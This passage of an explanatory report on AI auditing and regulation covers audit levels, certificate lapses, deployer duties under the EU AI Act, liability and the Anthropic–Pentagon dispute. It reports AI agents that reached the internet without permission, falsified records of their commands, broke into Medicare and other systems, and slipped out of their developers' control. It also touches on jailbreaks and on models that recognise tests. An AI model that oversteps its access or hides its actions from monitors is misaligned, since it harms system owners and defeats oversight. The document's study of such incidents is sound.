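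An AAL-1 auditor would almost certainly have missed this danger, because the model that caused most of the damage was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

An AAL-2 auditor would have had a chance of catching the problem, because auditors at that level see records of past incidents. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to one of the cybersecurity tests, but they decided there was no need to stop it. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how significant the messages were. An auditor who happened to sample the right records might have questioned them. OpenAI also reports that the safeguards it uses for its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but the test ran without them. An auditor could have found that gap just by asking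 how closely the company monitored its internal tests.

AAL-3 offers the best chance of catching such an incident in time. Its auditors cover every internal model and follow staff messages about safety, so they would have had about six weeks between the first sightings in May and the start of the relevant events on 8 July. OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

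Even at AAL-3, the auditors would have depended on records that the agents were trying to falsify. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents made it look as if they had run a different command, although only in small trials. The tamper-evident logs of AAL-4 defend against this. Brundage and colleagues included them with dishonest companies in mind, but a dishonest model is also a reason to have them, even when the company cooperates.

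The incident also shows that a finding can expire before anyone knows it needs review. An auditor might have had good evidence in April that the test environment kept agents apart. By the end of May that conclusion would have been wrong, because agents had found a use for an internal service that its operators hadn't foreseen.

### Conditions, schedules and certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that every certificate list the conditions on which it rests, such as the version of the model, its safety settings and the way customers reach it. The certificate should also say which changes call for a new evaluation. They would match the timing of reviews to the speed at which each part of a company changes:

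| What can change | When to review it | Example for the triage assistant's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security, response to incidents | Once or twice a year | Staff begin to skip steps in the release procedure |
| Models and major decisions | After each training run, release or incident | The developer trains the model further on hospital notes |
| Settings, model behaviour, patterns of use | Continuously, by automatic monitoring | An engineer relaxes a filter |

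If a condition no longer holds, the certificate should lapse or drop to a lower level until someone has reviewed the change. Alternatively, it could expire after a fixed period. Other industries already have similar rules. In aviation, for example, an organisation must apply to amend its certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

The *R-BED* framework (2026) uses a register that records, for each piece of evidence, the exact configuration tested, the components the evidence depends on, the date of the next review and the events that would trigger an earlier one. If a component changes, an entry may need no action, a review by a person to confirm that the evidence still holds, or a new test. For example, connecting the triage assistant to the hospital's email might require a new test of whether the assistant can help an attacker, but would not affect a finding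 about the developer's governance.

The register's weakness is that someone has to list the dependencies in advance. An auditor of OpenAI's test environment might not have thought to list the internal service for installing software, where the agents left their messages.

Reviews triggered by incidents have a similar weakness, because somebody has to notice the incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that an incident can stay hidden for months. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to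 real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case in them, from January. A certificate that should have lapsed in January would have looked valid for seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

Thorough reviews are also expensive. METR estimates that its investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which is within the range that Brundage and colleagues projected for a whole AAL-1 audit.

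### How long a yearly finding stays current

A short calculation shows how quickly a yearly audit falls behind. Suppose material changes, meaning those big enough to undermine a finding, arrive at random at an average rate of *r* a month. The chance that none has arrived *t* months after the audit is e^(−*rt*). If the auditor refreshes the finding every *T* months, the average share of the time for which it is current is

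(1 − e^(−*rT*)) ÷ (*rT*).

With one material change a month and one audit a year, *rT* is 12 and the share is about 8%. In other words, the finding is current for about one month in twelve, until the first change. More frequent audits help, but slowly:

| Time between audits | Share of the time the finding is current |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 8% |
| 6 months | 17% |
| 3 months | 32% |
| 1 month | 63% |
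| 1 week | 89% |

Auditors would do better to review a system when it changes than on a fixed schedule. Suppose each change triggers a review, which also covers any changes made during the review. If the review takes a week, its finding then stays valid for an average of a month, so the finding is current about 81% of the time. If the review takes three months, as an AAL-2 audit might, the share falls to 25%. A certificate that lapses after every change is therefore of little use unless auditors can renew it quickly.

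The calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that every change invalidates every finding. If only one change in ten affects a particular claim, a yearly audit keeps that claim current about 58% of the time. This is another reason to give each claim its own conditions. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois may be adequate for checking who can approve a release, but it is a poor way to find out what this week's version of a model can do.

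### What counts as a material change

Deciding when an assurance conclusion expires requires a definition of which changes matter. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be before it matters, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no such consensus, for example on how much a model's abilities must change before it needs a new certificate.

An edit's effect on a system's behaviour is a better guide to whether an assurance conclusion still holds than the size of the edit. An engineer can give a model a new ability by connecting it to a tool with one line of code, or move it to a new data centre without changing its behaviour. However, the auditor can only learn the effect by testing the system.

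Setting the threshold for reassessment too low wastes auditors' time, and there are few auditors. Suppose a developer makes 50 changes a year, two of which undermine the auditor's finding, and each review costs $40,000. Reviewing every change costs $2 million. A higher threshold might trigger only five reviews, for $200,000, but catch just one of the two changes. The lower threshold is then worth using only if the missed change would have done more than $1.8 million of harm. These figures are invented, but someone has to make this kind of estimate with real ones. One of the practitioners consulted for *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) cautioned against reassessing a system after every minor change.

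A low threshold can also make a system less safe. If every update suspends the certificate, the developer has a reason to put off repairs, and buyers may face the same problem as buyers of Infineon's chips did. Urgent security fixes probably need an exception that allows the review to happen afterwards.

If the threshold is too high, small changes can add up without anyone reviewing them. Suppose a new review is due when a model's score on 100 cyberattack tasks rises by more than five. The audited version completes three tasks, and each of the next four updates adds four more. The model now completes 19 tasks, and no update has triggered a review. Comparing each update with the audited version, not the previous update, would have triggered one at the second update.

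Auditors could run a quick check after every change and a full review when the results of that check change. The quick check would catch large shifts but might miss small ones, because a limited number of error-free trials can't rule out a low error rate. If, after an update, the triage assistant told one in 50 urgent patients to wait, a rerun of 300 urgent cases would show at least one such error 99.8% of the time. If it told three in 1,000 to wait, which is still three times the developer's claimed limit, the rerun would show no errors 41% of the time. If auditors reused the same cases after every update, the model might also come to recognise them.

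Someone also has to decide whether a given change is material. A developer with an imminent release has an incentive to decide that it isn't. The auditor can reduce this temptation by writing the criteria for materiality into the certificate before anyone knows which updates they will delay.

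## What a buyer or deployer can control

A certificate that lapses when a system changes protects a buyer only if the buyer learns of the change. Whether it does depends on how it gets the model. Suppose a city benefits office wants an AI assistant for its rent support scheme. The assistant would read each application and its payslips, then recommend that a caseworker grant the application, refuse it or ask for more documents. The office could rent the assistant through an interface, sending each application to the developer's servers and receiving a recommendation back. It could also buy a licence and run a copy on its own machines, or download an open-weight model and build the assistant itself.

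### Who holds each layer

| Layer | Rented through an interface | Licensed copy on the city's machines | Downloaded open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | The office has a copy but may be unable to open it | Office |
| Further training | Developer, or the office through a service the developer sells | Whatever the licence allows | Office |
| Safety filters | Developer; the office can add its own | Office, unless the licence forbids changes | Office |
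| System instructions | Both | Office | Office |
| Tools and permissions | Office | Office | Office |
| Updates | Developer | The developer makes them and the office installs them | The office decides, but nobody has to make any |
| Logs | Both keep their own | Office | Office |
| Switching off | Either | Office | Office |

The office controls tools and permissions in all three cases, and these largely determine how much harm a mistake can do. A caseworker has a chance to catch a mistake if the assistant can only make proposals, but if it can send refusal letters, its mistakes go straight to the applicants. The office can choose these tools and permissions well without knowing anything about the model's internals.

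Safety restrictions are harder to assign because they exist in two places. Some are filters that run beside the model, and whoever runs the software can usually remove them. Others are trained into the weights, so the office receives them with any copy. It could train them away in a downloaded model, but a licence may forbid this. System instructions can also come from both the office and the developer, and a rented assistant may follow developer instructions that the office has never seen.

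A licensed copy stays the same until the office installs a new version, which helps keep an audit valid but also leaves known faults in place. A rented model can change or disappear on the developer's schedule, as happened to most of the models in Facchini's study within a year.

The office can always stop using the assistant, but it may not be able to manage without it. Suppose it receives 400 applications a week, and a caseworker can handle 20 a week by hand. If the office has cut its staff to eight since adopting the assistant, switching it off would leave 240 applications a week unprocessed.

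The office can control a layer without understanding it. With open weights, it controls almost everything but may know less about the model than a paying customer would, because no company has agreed to answer its questions.

### Duties that a deployer can meet

The EU AI Act lists deciding who is entitled to public assistance as a high-risk use of AI, so from December 2027 a European benefits office that uses AI for this will have duties of its own. Without the developer's help, it can only partly meet most of them.

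| Duty | What the office can do alone | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Train staff and check what they do | Accurate instructions |
| Put competent people in charge of oversight | Give caseworkers the time and authority to overrule the assistant | Where the assistant tends to fail |
| Use suitable input data | Reject unreadable scans | Which kinds of document the developer tested |
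| Monitor the system, report risks and suspend use | Track appeals and overruled proposals | News of changes and of faults found elsewhere |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Store what it sends and receives | Logs on the developer's servers |
| Assess the effect on people's rights before first use | Describe who applies and what a wrong refusal does to them | Error rates for different groups |
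| Tell applicants about the assistant and explain decisions | Send a notice and cite the rule applied | Why the assistant proposed a refusal |

The Act limits only the duties on logs and input data to what the deployer controls. For the other duties, it instead requires the developer to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. If those instructions are wrong, the office can follow them exactly and still watch for the wrong mistakes.

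The office also has information that the developer lacks, because it sees the applicants. Suppose it receives 20,000 applications a year, 5% of them from self-employed people, and the assistant wrongly proposes refusing 8% of the self-employed and 2% of everyone else. If the office checked 400 applications at random, about 20 would be from self-employed people, with one or two wrong refusals among them, which is too few to notice. If it checked 300 applications from self-employed people, it would find about 24 wrong refusals, compared with the six expected at the rate for everyone else. The office can do this without access to the model, but somebody has to suspect first that the assistant makes more errors with self-employed applicants.

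The duty to explain decisions may require knowledge that even the developer doesn't have. An applicant who loses rent support can ask for a clear explanation of the assistant's role and the main elements of the decision. This is easy if the caseworker refused because the applicant's income was over the limit, but if the caseworker just accepted the assistant's proposal, probably nobody can say with confidence why the model made it. The office can avoid this problem by requiring caseworkers to cite a rule and a document for every refusal.

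### When the office becomes the provider

The AI Act can also give a deployer the duties of a provider, its term for whoever places a system on the market. This happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last is easy to do by accident. Suppose a manager subscribes to an ordinary chat assistant and writes a page of instructions telling it how to judge applications for rent support. The model's weights haven't changed, but the manager's office is now the provider of a high-risk system and must assess and document it, despite knowing little about how the model was trained.

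The original developer then has to share the necessary information and give reasonable technical access, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. A developer can therefore avoid these obligations with a sentence in its terms, leaving the office with duties it can't perform. The office would be much safer buying a product sold for this purpose.

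General-purpose models have a separate rule. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose the office downloads a model with 200 billion parameters that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. It trains the model further on 100,000 old case files of 500 tokens each, going through them three times. By the rule of thumb for training compute, this takes

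6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10⁸) = 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations.

The limit is 10²⁵, about 55,000 times more, so an office that builds its own assistant is the provider of the assistant but will almost never become the provider of the model.

The one-third rule sensibly spares small organisations from documenting a model they didn't make. But further training can undo a safeguard, as it did in AISI's protein models, and training on the office's case files might unintentionally weaken some of the model's restrictions. Under the rule, nobody would be responsible for checking the modified model for this. Only the duties attached to the finished assistant would lead the office to check.

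### Who is liable for harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, even if customers only use it over a network. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive ties this liability to the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. But it can't use this defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, and that cause was still within its control. It keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through someone else. The developer of a rented assistant clearly can, and the developer of a licensed copy usually can too, even though the office decides when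 to install them.

The rules differ for open-weight models because the directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. A company is still liable for a product if it builds such a model into the product and sells it, or if it substantially modifies someone else's product without the manufacturer's consent and puts it back on the market. A city office that modifies a model for its own use may fall outside these rules, because they concern commercial activity, but national law on public authorities would still apply.

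For the benefits office's applicants, the kind of damage matters more than who had control. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A family that wrongly loses rent support has mainly lost money, which the directive doesn't cover, so it would have to appeal the decision or sue under other laws.

If an applicant does have a claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. Deployers can't compel disclosure this way, so the applicant might learn things about the assistant that the office couldn't find out before buying it.

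### Whether a customer can detect a swapped model

The office's monitoring also depends on the office getting the model it pays for. A company that hosts models for others can save money by secretly sending some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes ways for a host to avoid discovery, including mixing answers from both models and recognising test questions and answering them with the model the customer paid for.

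*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that needs only the returned text. The tester runs a separate copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

score = (surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.

Honest hosts use different settings, which tend to shift the scores of all the answers together. The tester first corrects for this by adjusting the assumed temperature, a setting for how randomly a model picks its words, until the scores center on zero. An occasional answer from another model will often still stand out. The tester then counts the answers that score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest hosts' settings would produce.

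The researchers simulated dishonest hosts by mixing in real answers from other models. When a substitute answered one in ten of 200 requests, the test caught at least 69% of the dishonest hosts in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings. The requests cost less than 16 cents. But detection depended on the substitute and who served it. Under ordinary user settings, the test caught 69% of hosts that mixed in the previous release of a Qwen model from one provider, but none when the same release came from its developer's own platform.

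False alarms matter too, because the office would be accusing a supplier of fraud. For the 26 ordinary honest services in the study, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. If the office tested that service every month and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be

1 − 0.931¹² ≈ 0.58.

The office should therefore repeat the test before it complains.

The method has two larger limits. It needs the weights of the advertised model, so customers can't use it on closed models. It also ignores changes in settings and system instructions because honest hosts make them too, but these changes can still invalidate an audit. For a closed model, the office can rerun a set of old applications with known correct answers every week. The results may show that the assistant has become worse, but not whether someone swapped the model, changed an instruction or relaxed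 a filter. Hardware proof of which model is running would show whether it was swapped, but the host has to provide that proof.

### What a contract can add

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments build audit requirements into their purchasing, with the strictest ones for areas such as health and defence. They also want public buyers to require frontier developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

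A single city has little bargaining power. If it pays $200,000 a year for the assistant, it won't pay for an AAL-1 audit that might cost $450,000. Sixty cities buying together could pay for one at $7,500 each, or refuse to buy from any developer that hasn't had one. The contract should name the claim as well as the level, because an AAL-1 audit of whether the model helps with cyberattacks doesn't cover wrongly refused rent support.

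Notice of changes is easier for the developer to grant and probably more useful to the office. The contract could fix the model version and require 90 days' notice before the developer retires it, as well as notice of any change to the filters or the developer's system instructions. The office would use that time to rerun its old applications. The contract can also fill gaps in the deployer's duties by giving the office access to logs on the developer's servers and quick warning of faults that other customers find.

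Exit rights determine whether the office can act when it learns of a problem. It needs its logs and instructions in a form that another supplier can use, and the right to keep the old version running while it switches. It also needs enough trained caseworkers to handle the work in the meantime, which no supplier can provide.

A buyer without its own experts may prefer to ask for a certificate. AIUC, the AI insurer, offers AIUC-1 for AI agents. Desai reports that AIUC and the American accountants' institute have announced a joint offering that combines it with SOC 2, an established examination of a service company's controls. It includes quarterly technical tests of the agents. Many people who recommend such certificates, including Desai, also sell them, and two of Brundage's co-authors worked at AIUC. The office should therefore ask which risks a certificate leaves out, as Desai herself advises.

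### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has far more bargaining power than a city. Its dispute with Anthropic shows what can happen when a powerful buyer and a developer both insist on control. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

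American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Department's position was much like that of the benefits office with a licensed copy. Anthropic supplied the model but could not see the Department's prompts, change a deployed copy or shut it down. Each new version was a separate model, which the Department and its cloud suppliers tested before use.

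Anthropic's contract terms for the Department prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. In autumn 2025, the Department asked it to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had written surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance could do. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

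The Department argued that the law and military commanders, not a company, should decide how the armed forces use a tool. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said that no supplier could have a veto over operations. The Department also worried that Claude might fail when soldiers needed it. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies as the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

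On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and the Department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

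### Two laws and two rulings

The Department made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two different courts, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). Judge Rita Lin in California provisionally blocked the designation under one law in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one on 25 September (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Cir. 2026).

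| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on defence systems | A 2018 law on federal purchasing |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does openly insisting on contract terms count? | No | It can, because no bad motive is necessary |
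| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No | Yes, because Anthropic could respond afterwards |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

The wording of the laws explains much of the difference. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, according to Bot Mutiny. The majority read "manipulate" to mean merely arranging or controlling something skilfully. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but thought the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

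But the courts also drew opposite conclusions from the same events about why the government acted. In the majority opinion, excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the judges point out that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years without losing any business, and that the Department acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin relied on other evidence. The memorandum justifying the designation counted Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and the government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

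The timeline supports the majority's account of what triggered the break. It doesn't explain the order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, which the government conceded it had no legal authority to issue. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from the Department's supply chain.

### Control of a copy or of the next version

The judges also disagreed about what control over a model means. The Department first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during an operation. It later dropped that argument and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged new version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the record contained no explanation of why the Department's tests of each version would be insufficient.

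The majority in Washington gave more weight to new versions. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it from performing some tasks that government users requested. Lin had considered one such case, involving the ordinary commercial model at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it. The majority thought a copy that Anthropic couldn't alter was not enough protection, because the Department could not keep using models "trapped in amber". The EU's liability directive similarly treats a manufacturer that can supply updates as still having control.

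Both arguments have some force. The Department's tests could easily miss a hidden behaviour, because a model can recognise a test or respond only to a rare trigger. But this is true of any developer's model, and the Department conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If the worry was sabotage, an auditor who could follow the training of each new version would have addressed it better than a change of supplier. Lin found no sign that the Department had seriously considered a less drastic measure, while the majority accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break rather than slowly investigate every use of Claude.

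An auditor can report which restrictions the model has and how reliably it performs a task, but no audit could have settled who decides what the military may do with it. The parties still have to agree on those terms.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the 2018 law as covering deliberate subversion by deception. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling makes ordinary licensing terms dangerous for federal contractors. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but its concern follows from the majority's reading. Under that reading, a developer that openly restricts the use of its model, and could train the restriction into the next version, may now count as a supply-chain risk.

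On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own statements point to different threats (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

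The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and on 20 November Morse was still writing about a possible rehearing. For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The wider ban on doing business with Anthropic has no effect unless a higher court reverses Lin.

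## Systems and uses that regulation does not reach

A law binds a company through something the state can grant, withhold or take away, such as permission to sell, a government contract or money. Leaving conscience and reputation aside, a company does better by obeying if

*p* × *S* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that the state detects a violation and can prove who committed it, *S* is what the state can then take, and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule. If the triage assistant's developer saves $2 million by skipping its safety tests and has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the state has to be able to take more than $20 million.

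In some cases *p* or *S* is close to zero. Nobody keeps a list of the people who have downloaded an open-weight model, and outsiders rarely learn about a model that a company uses only on its own premises. A foreign developer may own nothing that the state can seize, and to penalize military uses the state would have to punish itself.

### Open-weight models

A developer that rents out a model can close a customer's account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of these things to the copies. Removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China. Attackers may not need to spend that. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano,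 Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu.

The state can still regulate businesses that use such models openly. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither company had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one, so an inspector who traces products through sales records would find very little. People can also adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without mentioning where it came from.

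*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the committees' chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Known American companies would probably obey such a ban, although DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one of its models. Criminals would ignore it. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Washington debated a ban on open models during the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for such models.

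Controlling chips works better against training a model than against running one, because a government can find a building with 10,000 chips but can't keep track of every group of a dozen. The 10,000 chips in the earlier compute-accounting example would take about 87 days to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot's Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, has nearly three trillion parameters. If someone compresses each parameter to half a byte, the model takes up about 1.5 terabytes and fits in the memory of a dozen chips with 192 gigabytes each.

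Even control over training is imperfect. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 after the US government had restricted what American firms could supply to the company. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Export controls on chips also don't stop developers from collecting the outputs of American models to copy their abilities. The House chairmen cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers doing this through fraudulent accounts.

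The developer can also hold back, and Moonshot did. Before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
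| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The released model kept about 83% of the improvement over K3. An attacker can also choose DeepSeek's model instead, so one developer's restraint protects people only if the others show it too. Further training might also restore what Moonshot removed, as it did with the protein models that AISI studied.

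Anyone can get the weights of an open-weight model, including an auditor, who would normally need an AAL-3 engagement to see them. Certifying the model's filters is pointless if any user can delete them. It is more useful to certify what the model can do without them, which the auditor has to check before the developer publishes the weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. An auditor who started on 23 October would have had 12 days, but even an AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks.

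### Foreign developers

OpenAI is a foreign developer from Australia's perspective. On 19 June 2026, one of its internal agents, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

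The prime minister's office learned of this three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
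| Prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. If the law had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, the email would have been sent about 26 days earlier. That requirement would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. OpenAI found the incident only in a review of billions of past runs.

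Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Both steps could embarrass OpenAI but couldn't compel it to do anything. The government now plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

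Such a law could make prompt incident reports a condition of access to the Australian market, where OpenAI has customers. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. A government's leverage depends on how valuable its market is, though, and a developer that finds a small country's rules too burdensome can leave, even though its agents could still reach that country's servers.

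Every foreign developer has a home government that could regulate it. The United States could regulate how OpenAI tests its agents, and China could decide what Zhipu and Moonshot may publish. According to the House chairmen, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. But Australia depends on governments that are not accountable to Australian voters and that may benefit from a company whose mistakes happen abroad.

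### Models in use only inside the company

Product laws usually begin to apply at the sale. The EU AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. This exemption makes less sense for an agent with an internet connection than for most products, because the agent can harm people outside the laboratory during development, while a prototype pacemaker cannot. The agents that attacked Medicare and Hugging Face were both working inside OpenAI.

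California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections while training and experimenting with its models. There can be a good reason to do this, because testers have to remove a model's safeguards to find out the worst it can do, and auditors do the same at AAL-2. But containment then matters more than it would for a finished product.

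The illegal act may leave no trace that outsiders can recognise. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times and had disclosed only 27 of these incidents publicly. The regular summaries that Illinois will require on internal use should help, but the developer writes them and can include only what it has noticed.

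Compute accounting is a partial substitute, because a company can't train a very large model without a data centre. But it reveals only large projects, and the Medicare agent's run would have used too little compute to stand out.

Insurance reaches further into the company than regulation does. An insurer pays for the damage whether or not the model was for sale, so it has a reason to ask how the developer isolates its tests and to charge more if the isolation is poor. This works only if the policy covers AI. Some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude it, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to quickly approve or reject those requests.

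An insurer pays for losses only up to the limit of the policy. If that limit is $2 billion, a disaster that does $100 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $2 billion, so the insurer has no financial reason to pay for precautions that would prevent only the larger one. In November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Companies list remote dangers in disclosures to investors to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the point about the limits of insurance is sound.

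### Military and national security uses

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A version of the triage assistant made only for army field hospitals would be exempt, while the same software in a civilian hospital would be high-risk, even though a patient could die from being put in the wrong category in either setting. If the supplier later offered the army version to civilian hospitals, the system would have to comply with the Act from then on.

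The exemption exists because the EU's member states keep responsibility for their own national security, and because publishing an assessment of a weapon's weaknesses would help an enemy. But it leaves the most dangerous uses of AI outside the most detailed AI law.

The main substitute for regulation is control over spending. A defence ministry can refuse to buy a system that hasn't passed its tests, and a parliament can refuse to fund one. A developer can also set conditions on how the military uses its model, although Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how this may hurt the developer. Auditors with security clearances could examine a military system as thoroughly as a civilian one and report to a minister or a closed parliamentary committee. That would give assurance only to people within the state that operates the system. Everyone else, including the governments most worried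 about the system, would have to rely on what those people said.

### Courts after the harm

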